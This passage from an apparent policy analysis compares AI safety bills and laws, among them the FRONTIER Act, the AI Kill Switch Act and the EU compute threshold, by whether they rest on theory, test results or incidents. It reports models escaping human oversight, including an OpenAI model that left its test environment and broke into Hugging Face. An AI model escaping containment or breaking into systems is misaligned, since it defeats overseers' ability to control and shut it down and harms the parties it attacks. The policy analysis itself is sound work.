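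Their argument is persuasive for these rules, which are much less burdensome than a ban and can produce evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared. Much harsher measures would still need evidence first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids part of the problem they describe, because companies could not delay the government by refusing to take part in the tests. But the bill would also prohibit developers from the beginning from deploying their systems unless they complied, which would restrict them before anyone knew what the tests would find.

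### Theory, tests and incidents

None of the laws and bills compared here uses a power-seeking theorem as its trigger. Of the proposals, the ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to relying on theoretical possibility, because they start from a model of an agent and expect tests to be unreliable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also concerns machines that nobody has tested. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is based on the assumption that larger training runs produce more dangerous models, but once the duty begins, providers have to test the particular model.

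Anthropic based its 2025 decision on tests that had become inconclusive. Test results also influenced some lawmakers. LawAI reports that after the announcement of the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Trahan decided to support the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act. A model's demonstrated hacking ability is good evidence for requiring stronger security, but weaker evidence that the model would use that ability against people on its own initiative.

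Other proposals followed incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards, citing models that had escaped human oversight. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called the danger "no longer theoretical" after an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

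Yet the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

The incidents were also far less severe than the catastrophes some of these rules are meant to prevent. Baker Botts found no disclosed case that caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Past escapes are enough to justify a duty to report escapes, but a power to stop a model before it kills more than 50 people also relies on a judgement about what a more capable model could do after it escaped.
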